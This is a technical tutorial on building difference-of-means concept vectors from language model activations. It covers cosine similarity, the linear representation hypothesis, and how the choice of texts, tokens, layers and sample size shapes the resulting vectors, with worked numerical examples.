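# Difference-of-means concept vectors in language models: building them, subtracting a global mean, and reading concepts by cosine similarity

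## Activations, directions and cosine similarity

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as truth, sadness or refusal. The simplest way to build one is to take the model's average internal state over texts that express the concept and subtract its average over texts that do not. Researchers can then score a new text by how closely the model's internal state on that text points along this direction. They don't have to question the model or train a second one to interpret it. The method relies on an assumption about how language models store information, and that assumption has known exceptions.

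### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "truthfulness" may become "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from one token's position to another's, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately.

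Both steps compute something from the incoming list and add the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After layer 20, the stream at a given token is the token's embedding plus everything the first 20 layers have added at that position. An activation is the value of this sum for one token at one layer. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a text of 200 tokens produces 6,400 activations, one for each pairing of token and layer. Because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, an activation reflects the text up to that point as well as its own token.

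The structure of the residual stream gives no reason to expect that a particular number in every activation, such as the 17th, measures a concept like sadness. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every layer's weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The rotation changes the individual numbers but preserves lengths and angles. That is a good reason to treat an activation as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and to look for concepts among the directions of that space.

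### Length, projection and cosine

The arithmetic of arrows works in 4,096 dimensions just as it does on squared paper. To get the dot product of two arrows, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. An arrow's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is Pythagoras's theorem. The other two quantities build on these, for an activation a and a concept vector v:

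- projection of a on v = (a · v) ÷ (length of v)
- cosine similarity of a and v = (a · v) ÷ (length of a × length of v)

The projection measures how far the activation extends along the concept's direction. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the activation and that direction, not on the activation's length. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

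Let the concept vector be (4, 3), which has length 5. For the activation (6, 8), of length 10, the dot product is 6 × 4 + 8 × 3 = 48, the projection is 48 ÷ 5 = 9.6, and the cosine similarity is 48 ÷ 50 = 0.96. Three more activations show how the projection and the cosine similarity can change differently.

| Activation | Length | Dot product with (4, 3) | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
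| (6, 8) | 10 | 48 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| (12, 16) | 20 | 96 | 19.2 | 0.96 |
| (15, 0) | 15 | 60 | 12 | 0.80 |
| (-3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the activation doubles its projection but doesn't change the cosine. The activation (15, 0) has a larger projection than (6, 8) but a smaller cosine, so the two scores can rank the same pair of texts in opposite orders.

Two directions picked at random in a space of d dimensions have a cosine whose typical size is about 1/√d, which is 0.71 in the plane but 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 looks small, but it would be more than twelve times the chance level in 4,096 dimensions if activations scattered evenly in all directions. In fact they lean towards a shared direction, a tendency called anisotropy, which is the reason for subtracting a mean. Because random directions are usually nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, a cosine near zero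 is also weak evidence about how two concepts are related. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount how this weakened a claim that vectors for independent concepts are perpendicular, since vectors for random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Scoring a text against a direction makes sense only if the concept has a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that many concepts do. As *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it, a property corresponds at least approximately to a single direction, and an activation's projection onto that direction increases as the property becomes more present in the text.

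An activation is often described as a sum f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …, in which each v is the direction of one concept and each f is the amount of that concept present. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) sets out this view and disputes part of it. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, only nearly so, and the scheme works because few concepts are present at once. Researchers call this crowding of directions superposition, and it limits how well any score can isolate one concept. For example, if two concept vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.1, a text with 8 units of the second concept and none of the first still has a projection of 0.8 on the first. Crowding can also distort the vector itself. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns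 that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting texts may include other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept.

Researchers have only partial explanations of why training would produce such directions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false with false. Separating true statements from false ones lowers the error in predicting later tokens. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later learned to separate true from false along a line. Lee and colleagues note that the best-known proofs cover only the last layer, immediately before the model turns its activation into a prediction. The evidence for the middle layers, where much of the work on concept vectors is done,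 is experimental.

Some of that support is strong, and it also shows how much the results depend on how a researcher defines the concept. One of the early experiments that Lee and colleagues review used a small GPT model trained on game records from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy. That result alone would have looked like evidence against the hypothesis. When the classifiers instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%.

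The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all concepts have their own direction, is false on present evidence. The weak version, that some do, has far better support, as Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is close to unfalsifiable, because a failure with one concept doesn't refute it. Nor does a success with sentiment in one model show whether honesty has a direction in another. They want researchers to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the test data each time. That seems right for anyone building a concept vector, who should treat the hypothesis as an assumption to test in each case. Directions can also change between layers or languages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026)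 observes, so a vector computed at one layer may not work at the next.

The days of the week are the best known exception. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension and found that the days and the months are each arranged in calendar order around a circle. A single direction cannot represent this arrangement. If the days sit evenly on a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, and the concept vector points from the centre to Wednesday, then Wednesday has a cosine of 1, while Tuesday and Thursday both have 0.62 and cannot be distinguished by their scores.

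Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models compute with them in problems such as counting days forward from Monday. Two later papers complicate this picture. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, through 28 neurons shared across these tasks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the space between the days is mostly empty. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day, fitted a closed curve through the seven averages, and pushed activations around the curve in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Mentioning a clock time moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees along the ring,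 while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and activations from ordinary web text fell into seven clusters.

The circular arrangement of the days of the week only partly limits concept vectors. "Wednesday" can have a direction, from the centre of the circle to its cluster, but no single direction represents "day of the week" as a scale. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including numbers on a spiral.

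### From word vectors to language models

Word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context, made arithmetic with meanings famous. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". They measured nearness by cosine and left the question's own words out of the search. On their test of nearly 20,000 analogies, one of their models, Skip-gram, correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions but under 30% on a larger benchmark. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*,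 used directions inside image models, which they called concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept, such as striped things, from random pictures, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary. When they sorted pictures of stripes by cosine similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Because these vectors come from a trained classifier, Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, counts them as a precursor of difference-of-means vectors and not as the same construction.

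The approach spread in language model research from 2023. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted directions for concepts including honesty, emotion and power-seeking, and scored texts by the dot product. They usually applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, to differences between paired activations. They mentioned the difference between cluster means as one alternative, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) made it their main proposal in *The Geometry of Truth*. They recorded activations from Meta's LLaMA-2 models on simple true and false statements and subtracted the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. In the larger models, the resulting vector classified new statements about as well as trained probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to labelled activations. In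 seven of eight comparisons, adding the vector to the activations or subtracting it also changed these models' answers more than using the probes' directions did.

### What the vectors are for

Monitoring is the most practical use. The model already computes its activations, so a readout, meaning any score or label computed from them, adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes readouts that monitor for misuse of Google's Gemini models, and Google has deployed such readouts in versions that the public uses. These readouts are trained probes, so they are evidence that activations are worth monitoring, but not that a difference of means would work for this purpose. Existing probe designs also failed when inputs grew from short to long, a change that any readout would have to handle.

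Researchers also use concept vectors to study what happens inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used cosine similarity to compare these vectors with the model's activations on prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. Anthropic has since included emotion probes in the welfare assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

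In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark added a truth vector built from statements about cities to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish words. The model's verdicts moved 77% of the way towards those it gave on true statements. An experiment like this can show that the direction influences behaviour, whereas measuring how far an activation points along the vector shows only that the direction correlates with the concept. Steering has a weaker record as a way of controlling a model. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of locating concepts with many values, such as animals or countries, and none consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt.

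The whole procedure, from texts to tested vector, has six steps:

1. Collect texts that express the concept, and other texts to compare them with.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at a chosen layer and chosen tokens.
3. Average the activations over each set of texts.
4. Subtract the comparison average from the concept's average. With many concepts at once, the comparison is usually a global mean, an average that stands for what all the activations share.
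5. Score new texts by projection or by cosine similarity.
6. Test the scores on texts that played no part in building the vector, and test the vector by steering. A common measure for the scores is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

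## Choosing the texts, the tokens and the layer

A difference of means also captures whatever varies with the concept in the chosen texts, such as topic, length or writing style. How well the vector isolates the concept therefore depends largely on which texts the researcher chooses and which tokens and layer the activations come from.

### How an unbalanced topic enters the vector

Suppose activations have only two numbers. Sadness adds 2 to the first number, and a hospital setting adds 3 to the second. A researcher collects sad texts, 80% of which are set in hospitals, and comparison texts, of which only 20% are. The average activation is (2, 2.4) for the sad texts and (0, 0.6) for the comparison texts, so the difference of means is (2, 1.8). Nearly half of this "sadness vector" comes from the hospital setting, so a new text set in a hospital can score high on sadness even if it isn't sad.

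| New text | Activation | Projection on (2, 1.8) | Projection on (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad story on a beach | (2, 0) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cheerful story in a hospital | (0, 3) | 2.0 | 0 |

The cheerful story scores higher for sadness than the sad one. Collecting more texts doesn't fix this, because chance differences average out as the sets grow, but the 1.8 remains as long as the proportions stay at 80% and 20%. If half the texts on each side took place in hospitals, the vector would be (2, 0), which gives the scores in the last column.

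### Contrast sets

Matched pairs are the most direct way to balance topics. The researcher takes a passage that expresses the concept and rewrites it to remove only that concept. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, did this for seven of 17 concepts. For hedging, the negative was the same passage with words like "perhaps" removed or replaced by more assertive ones. The two versions could differ in length by at most 25 tokens, so that they could not be told apart by length. For the other ten concepts, Agarwal sampled the negatives independently, often from a different kind of source. The "bureaucratic" passages came from US legislation and their negatives from Yelp reviews, so a vector built from them also contains other differences between legislation and reviews, such as their subject matter.

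The six easiest concepts in this benchmark, with AUROCs above 0.90 for most methods, all had independently sampled negatives. The five hardest all had matched rewrites as negatives. Agarwal concludes that the models barely represent the hard concepts at the chosen layers. That may be right, but part of the gap is probably because topic and genre could help distinguish positives from negatives only in the first group.

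Four of the hard concepts scored between 0.39 and 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Such scores can result from putting one half of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data, because the training data then contain a near copy of each test passage with the opposite label. Whatever the cause here, both halves of a pair belong on the same side of the split. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, split a set of true and false answers by question, so that all the answers to a question were on the same side.

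The content of the pairs can also be wrong. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, all written by language models, and 31 people checked a sample of 180 pairs. For each of 14 concepts, raters judged the pairs valid at least 76% of the time. For moral valence, they did so only 45% of the time, because the negative texts were morally bad when they should have been morally neutral. Subtracting the mean of the bad texts from the mean of the good texts gives a usable scale from bad to good, but neutral texts fall in the middle, so the vector can't show whether a text has any moral content. High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, because opposites are easy to separate.

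Henry also found that about 72% of the pairs for "exfiltration", the theft of data, had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the swaps are random, the vector points in the opposite direction and has 44% of the length it would have with correct labels (0.28 - 0.72 = -0.44). Reading a few dozen pairs before computing anything would catch both kinds of error.

Writing a separate set of negatives for each concept becomes laborious when a study needs dozens of concepts. The alternative is to write texts for every concept on the same list of topics, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for their emotion stories. Each topic then contributes equally to every concept's average, so subtracting the average across all the concepts cancels it. The researcher also doesn't have to decide what "not sad" means. However, each vector describes a concept only relative to the others in the set. If all the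 emotions are unpleasant, the subtraction also removes their shared unpleasantness. The topics can also become unbalanced, for example if a model asked for a joyful story about a funeral changes the subject.

The method that needs the least text is a single short prompt per word, such as "Tell me about trumpets". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used one prompt for each of a list of concrete nouns and subtracted the average over 50 baseline words, such as "jackets" and "gondolas". Every word appears in the same format, so the format cancels, but each concept has only one prompt, so random variation in that prompt's activations isn't averaged out. For abstract concepts like betrayal, the paper used 20 positive and 20 negative sentences instead. If activations vary between texts with a standard deviation of 1 along some irrelevant direction, the vector's random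 error along that direction is √(1/1 + 1/50) = 1.01 with one prompt against 50 words, but √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32 with 20 texts on each side.

A single prompt also captures something different from a set of expressive texts, because a request like "Tell me about sadness" mentions sadness without expressing it. Single prompts are therefore reasonable for objects and topics but doubtful for emotions, honesty or tone. Matched pairs seem the best default for a single concept, and texts on shared topics seem best for a large set of concepts, provided that someone checks the texts.

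### Which tokens to average

The model produces an activation for every token, but the researcher needs one per text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common ways to get it: taking the last token's activation, averaging the activations of all tokens, or taking the largest value in each dimension across all tokens (max pooling).

The argument for using the last token is that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can reflect the whole text. Averaging over tokens makes the result depend less on any single token, but dilutes a concept that appears in only a few words. Max pooling preserves brief signals but is more sensitive to outliers.

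Experiments don't produce a single winner:

- Sadeghi and Becker compared the rules on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the last token reached an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969, and averaging lowered this by 0.007 to 0.016. For sentiment in Yelp reviews, averaging was better by 0.006 to 0.015, though these gains were not significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. They suggest that sentiment is spread over the whole review.
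- Agarwal used longer passages, mostly of 300 to 500 tokens. Averaging over all tokens scored 0.770 and the last token 0.764. The last token was less consistent, ranging from 0.751 to 0.777 across three models, while the average ranged from 0.767 to 0.775.
- *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also reports that results from the last token can be unstable and depend on the model, while averaging and max pooling behaved alike.
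- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* scored texts for environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for environmental content and max pooling for the other two.

Agarwal's paper describes the scores as those of a trained probe, but their average over all 19 token rules, 0.737, is the same figure it lists for difference of means. It isn't clear which method produced the ranking, but the gap between the two standard token rules is small either way.

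Token choice may matter more for steering. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracted vectors for 512 concepts from Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the token, and found that this made a very large difference to how well the vectors steered the model. It didn't use difference of means, so the effect may be a different size for vectors built that way.

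Some researchers skip the opening tokens of a passage and average over the rest. At the first few tokens, the model has processed too little text to reflect the concept. In Agarwal's comparison, the first token alone scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Suppose a concept contributes nothing for the first 50 tokens of a 200-token passage and 4 units at each token after that. Its average contribution is 3 units over the whole passage and 4 units from token 51 onward.

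That dilution does little harm by itself, because it shortens the vector without changing its direction, and cosine similarity ignores length. But if the openings also differ between the sets in some other way, for instance because the sad stories tend to begin with the weather, leaving them out removes a confound. Cutting too much loses information. Agarwal's averages over only the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens scored 0.760 to 0.766, slightly below the score for averaging over the full passage. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out that a gain from averaging over everything doesn't show which part of the text produced it. Researchers with long passages can test a few starting points on spare data.

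The rule for choosing tokens should also fit how the vector will be used. AUROC fell by up to 0.10 when Sadeghi and Becker applied a vector built from last tokens to every token in a text and kept the highest score. If a monitor will score every token, it is safer to build its vector by averaging over many positions.

### Picking a layer

Middle to late layers are the usual choice because early layers mostly process individual tokens and grammar, and the last few prepare the prediction of the next token. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, built vectors for 20 emotions at four layers of the 24-layer SmolLM2. The average cosine between the vectors was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. At layers 6 and 24, the vectors for different emotions pointed in nearly the same direction.

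Comparing layers in this way is called a layer sweep. It costs little, because a single run of the model produces the activations at every layer:

1. Run the model on all the texts and store the activations at, say, ten layers.
2. Compute a separate concept vector at each layer from the training texts.
3. Score a second set of texts, the validation set, using each vector at its own layer.
4. Keep the layer with the best result, and measure its accuracy on a third set that has played no part so far.

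Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in three models. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The AUROC is for the best of six related directions, one of which is the difference of means. The steering effect is for the difference of means alone, with the strength adjusted to cause a fixed amount of disturbance on unrelated text. Steering is measured in different units for the two concepts, so its effects can only be compared within a column.

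| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | -0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

For detection, the choice of layer hardly matters from three eighths of the model's depth upwards, where the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across layers. It matters far more for steering. At layer 28, the truthfulness vector still detected truthfulness well but had almost no steering effect, while the sentiment vector steered best at that layer. A layer that works well for detection may therefore be a poor place to test whether the direction influences behaviour.

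A middle layer is a good starting point, but it isn't always the best choice. Agarwal considered three candidate layers per model and chose layer 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

The validation set in step 3 is needed because picking the best layer on the test set and reporting that same score tends to overstate the accuracy. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 measurements would be about 0.84 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing among several directions at one layer carries the same risk. Sadeghi and Becker checked this by choosing the best direction at each layer on one half of their held-out data and reporting its score on the other half.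 The scores changed little, which is reassuring for sets of a thousand or more texts but is weaker evidence for a set of fifty. Agarwal picked layers using only the training data and the simplest averaging rule, so that the choice wouldn't favour any of the more elaborate rules being compared.

Besides accuracy, a sweep can use the separation score, which is the distance between the two class averages divided by the typical spread within a class. If the averages are 6 apart and the total variances within the two classes are 14 and 18, the spread is the square root of the mean variance, √16 = 4, and the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A sweep can also use the average cosine between the vectors for different concepts, as the SmolLM2 sweep does. A lower average cosine means better separation.

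The average cosine between concept vectors is no longer a useful criterion for choosing a layer once the researcher has subtracted the average of all the concepts. The vectors then add up to zero, so if 21 of them have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly -0.05 however they are arranged. Any departure from that value comes from unequal lengths, so the measure is little help in judging whether the model separates the concepts. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) selected layers by this criterion.

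### How concepts form across depth

Work by Henry in 2026 suggests that a concept may not have a single best layer. Henry computed difference-of-means vectors at every layer for 17 concepts in each of 29 models. A plot of the separation score against depth usually has one or more peaks, and Henry treats the layers around each peak as a zone in which the concept forms. The absolute cosine similarity between the vectors at the start and end of a zone averaged only 0.285.

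Noise in the estimates doesn't explain this. When Henry split the texts in half and computed a vector from each half at the same layer, the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of the models. That check was done at the peaks, where estimates are steadiest, so noise would probably lower the cosine somewhat more at the start of a zone, but the gap is still too large to dismiss as noise. A vector from one layer is a poor substitute for the vector at another, even when both layers separate the same texts.

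The same project found that separability peaks at more than one layer for many concepts. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the separability of the order of events in time peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. Across 34 such cases, Henry found that the average cosine between the shallow and deep vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A direct test against the embeddings of related words found no difference between the shallow and deep vectors, so it did not support the idea that the shallow ones reflect particular words and the deep ones reflect meaning in context.

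Concepts also peak at different depths within one model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, negation peaks at layer 13 and credibility at layer 45, so a study that reads many concepts at one layer will miss the peak for some of them. A concept's relative depth in one model is also not a safe guide to its depth in another. The first version of Henry's paper reported that concepts form in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. The corrected version reports 0.05 for the same seven concepts, though a larger analysis of 17 concepts finds a moderate correlation of 0.40.

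Henry tested whether the vector works best just after it stops turning by removing directions from the activations and measuring how much of the separation survived at the final layer. Removing the direction just past each zone worked better than removing the one at the peak in 341 of the 493 combinations. But layers past the zone are also deeper, so the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept. Compared with other layers of matched depth, the layers just past the zone did better in only 263 combinations, or 53%, about what chance would give. The results support trying layers beyond the peak, but not using Henry's procedure to choose a particular one.

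### How much the choices matter together

Jeong's two studies of emotion vectors show how much results can change when several settings differ. The earlier one, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared two sources of text. In one condition, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the activation halfway through each. In the other, the model processed three ready-made passages per emotion, and Jeong took the activation at the last token. The vectors from the model's own stories were more distinct in all seven comparisons. But the conditions also differed in the number of texts and the token position, and the later study limits the finding to those settings.

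That later study, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, covers twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a base version and an instruction-trained version from each of six families. It built every model's vectors the same way, using the last token of ready-made passages for 21 emotion categories (one of them neutral) and subtracting the average of all 21 categories. Each model has its own space, so vectors from different models can't be compared directly. Jeong instead computed the 210 cosines between pairs of emotions in each model, then used rank correlation to compare the order of the pairs in two models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

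With the procedure held fixed, quite different models arrange emotions in a similar way. Among the instruction-trained versions in five of the families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, correlated much less with the rest. In its base version, activations for unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.997, so activations for different emotions could differ only slightly in direction.

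Agreement nearly vanished when Jeong kept the same model but changed the extraction procedure. The results of two ways of extracting vectors from the model's own stories correlated at 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two procedures differed in eight settings: the number of prompts, the number of stories, whether the model sampled its words, the maximum length, the token, the layer, the use of a chat format, and the mean subtracted.

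The experiment changed all eight settings at once, so it can't show which of them mattered, and it covers only two models. One procedure used a single story per emotion, so its vectors must be noisy, and noise alone pushes a correlation towards zero. Numerical precision may have changed as well, because the paper's main text describes the one-story condition as running at reduced precision, while a figure caption gives it full 16-bit precision. The result shows that two studies can both report "vectors from generated stories" and get unrelated geometries, but not that a modest change to one setting would have this effect.

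Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. To save memory, researchers often round a model's weights from 16 bits to 8, which allows only 256 different values. With the eight settings held fixed, Jeong found that the 16-bit and 8-bit versions correlated at 0.215 in Mistral 7B and 0.527 in Llama-3.1-8B. But each version appears to have written its own stories, in which case part of the difference comes from the texts. The models also always chose the most likely next word, so repeated runs of one prompt would give the same story, and 50 samples from five prompts may contain only five distinct stories.

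A comparison in Mistral 7B suggests caution about all of these correlations. Switching from ready-made passages to generated stories gave a correlation of 0.091, and changing the precision gave 0.215. Changing both at once gave 0.409, closer agreement than either change alone. Running both versions of a model on identical texts would isolate the effect of precision. Until someone does this, anyone who builds vectors on a 16-bit model and then monitors an 8-bit copy should retest the vectors on the copy.

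## Computing the vector from averages

Once a researcher has chosen the texts, the tokens and the layer, they have one activation per text. They compute the vector by averaging these activations and subtracting one average from another. This takes seconds, but it is harder to tell how much of the resulting vector reflects the concept and how much reflects chance or some other difference between the texts.

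### Three recipes

Call the average activation over texts that express the concept m⁺, and the average over the comparison texts m⁻. Most concept vectors come from one of three formulas:

- Positive mean minus negative mean: v = m⁺ - m⁻
- Class mean minus grand mean: v = (mean for one concept) - (average of the means for all K concepts)
- One word minus baseline words: v = (activation for the word) - (average activation for about 100 other words)

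Marks and Tegmark's truth vector is the mean of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative examples. If the examples come in matched pairs, subtracting within each pair and then averaging the differences gives the same vector, because averaging is linear.

Sofroniew and colleagues used the grand mean for their emotion vectors, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) did the same in a Gemma model, separately at each of its 46 layers.

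The one-word recipe comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether Claude models can report that a researcher has added a vector to their activations. Lindsey took the activation at the last token before the reply to each "Tell me about" prompt and subtracted the average activation for the baseline words. The paper's appendix lists 100 baseline words, from "desks" and "bacon" to "justice" and "velocities". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied the recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. Hahami and colleagues used a slight variant, averaging over all the prompt's tokens instead of taking the last one.

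What a reversed vector means depends on how the vector was built. If it was built from true minus false statements, reversing it gives a direction for falsehood. The reverse of the "dust" vector points away from dust and towards the average of 100 unrelated words, and Lindsey points out that this direction has no obvious meaning.

### When the recipes give the same direction

With only two classes, it makes no difference to the direction whether the researcher subtracts the negative mean or the mean of all the texts. Let p be the share of texts that are positive. The overall mean m is then p m⁺ + (1 - p) m⁻, so

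m⁺ - m = m⁺ - p m⁺ - (1 - p) m⁻ = (1 - p)(m⁺ - m⁻)

Suppose the positive mean is (6, 2), the negative mean is (2, 0), and a quarter of the texts are positive. The overall mean is then (3, 0.5). Subtracting it from the positive mean gives (3, 1.5), which is 0.75 times the class difference of (4, 2). The concept vector's length matters for steering, but cosine similarity and projection don't depend on it, so every text gets the same score with either vector.

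Similarly, with more than two concepts, subtracting the grand mean of K classes from one class mean gives (1 - 1/K) times the difference between that class mean and the average of the other K - 1 class means. In a set of 171 emotions, the grand-mean vector for sadness is therefore 170/171 times the positive-minus-negative vector that uses the other 170 emotions as negatives.

This holds when every concept counts equally in the grand mean. If the researcher averages over all texts instead, concepts with more texts count for more. With three or more concepts, that can change the vector's direction as well as its length.

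### What averaging cancels and what it leaves

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of texts have in common, including a large offset that all activations share. Features that vary randomly between texts, such as people's names, cancel only approximately, leaving an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. Any other average difference stays in the vector, as the hospital setting did in the sadness example.

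*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion vectors for a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, too few for individual habits of speech to average out. When the vectors for two emotions came from the same ten people, about a third of their apparent similarity came from the shared speakers rather than the emotions.

Subtracting an average over baseline words has a similar limit, because it removes a property's average level but leaves the differences between words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that 18.4% of the variation among its 500 concept vectors lay along one direction. That direction was nearly parallel (cosine 0.97) to one that promotes tokens like "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. It seems to reflect something like certainty, which each word's vector includes in some amount even though it is not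 part of what most of the words mean.

Two reasonable sets of texts for the same concept can also produce different vectors. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for one target from two kinds of training text. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, but only 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and -0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Some of that disagreement may be noise, which a larger sample would reduce.

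### How many texts a vector needs

A simple model of the noise shows how the number of texts affects the vector. Suppose each activation is the true mean of its class plus random noise, with standard deviation s in each of the d dimensions. Let D be the distance between the two true means and n the number of texts per class.

1. The average of n texts has a noise variance of s²/n in each dimension.
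2. The difference between two such averages has a noise variance of 2s²/n in each dimension.
3. Over all d dimensions, the squared length of the noise comes to about 2ds²/n.
4. In a high-dimensional space, random noise is almost perpendicular to the true difference. The two therefore form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the estimated vector is the long side.

The cosine between the estimated and the true vector is the true length divided by the estimated length:

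cosine = D ÷ √(D² + 2ds²/n) = 1 ÷ √(1 + 2ds²/(nD²))

The table gives results for d = 4,096, s = 1 and D = 4. The last column shows the AUROC the estimated vector would reach on new texts from the same two classes.

| Texts per class | Cosine with the true vector | Length of the estimate (true length 4) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 13.4 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 7.5 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 4.9 | 0.99 |
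| 5,000 | 0.95 | 4.2 | 1.00 |

With 50 texts per class, the estimated vector is mostly noise and more than three times too long. It still separates new texts fairly well, because the classes lie 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 standard deviations apart along it. A good AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a vector points in the right direction. The direction matters a great deal to anyone comparing angles between vectors, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a detector.

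The excess length also makes weakly separated classes look well separated. Varshney (2026) simulated two cases in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, each with 2,048 dimensions and 256 texts per class. The true distances were 3.0 and 0.5, in units of s, but the raw vectors had lengths of 5.00 and 4.03. Subtracting the expected noise, 2ds²/n, from the squared length before taking the square root gave estimates of 2.99 and 0.44.

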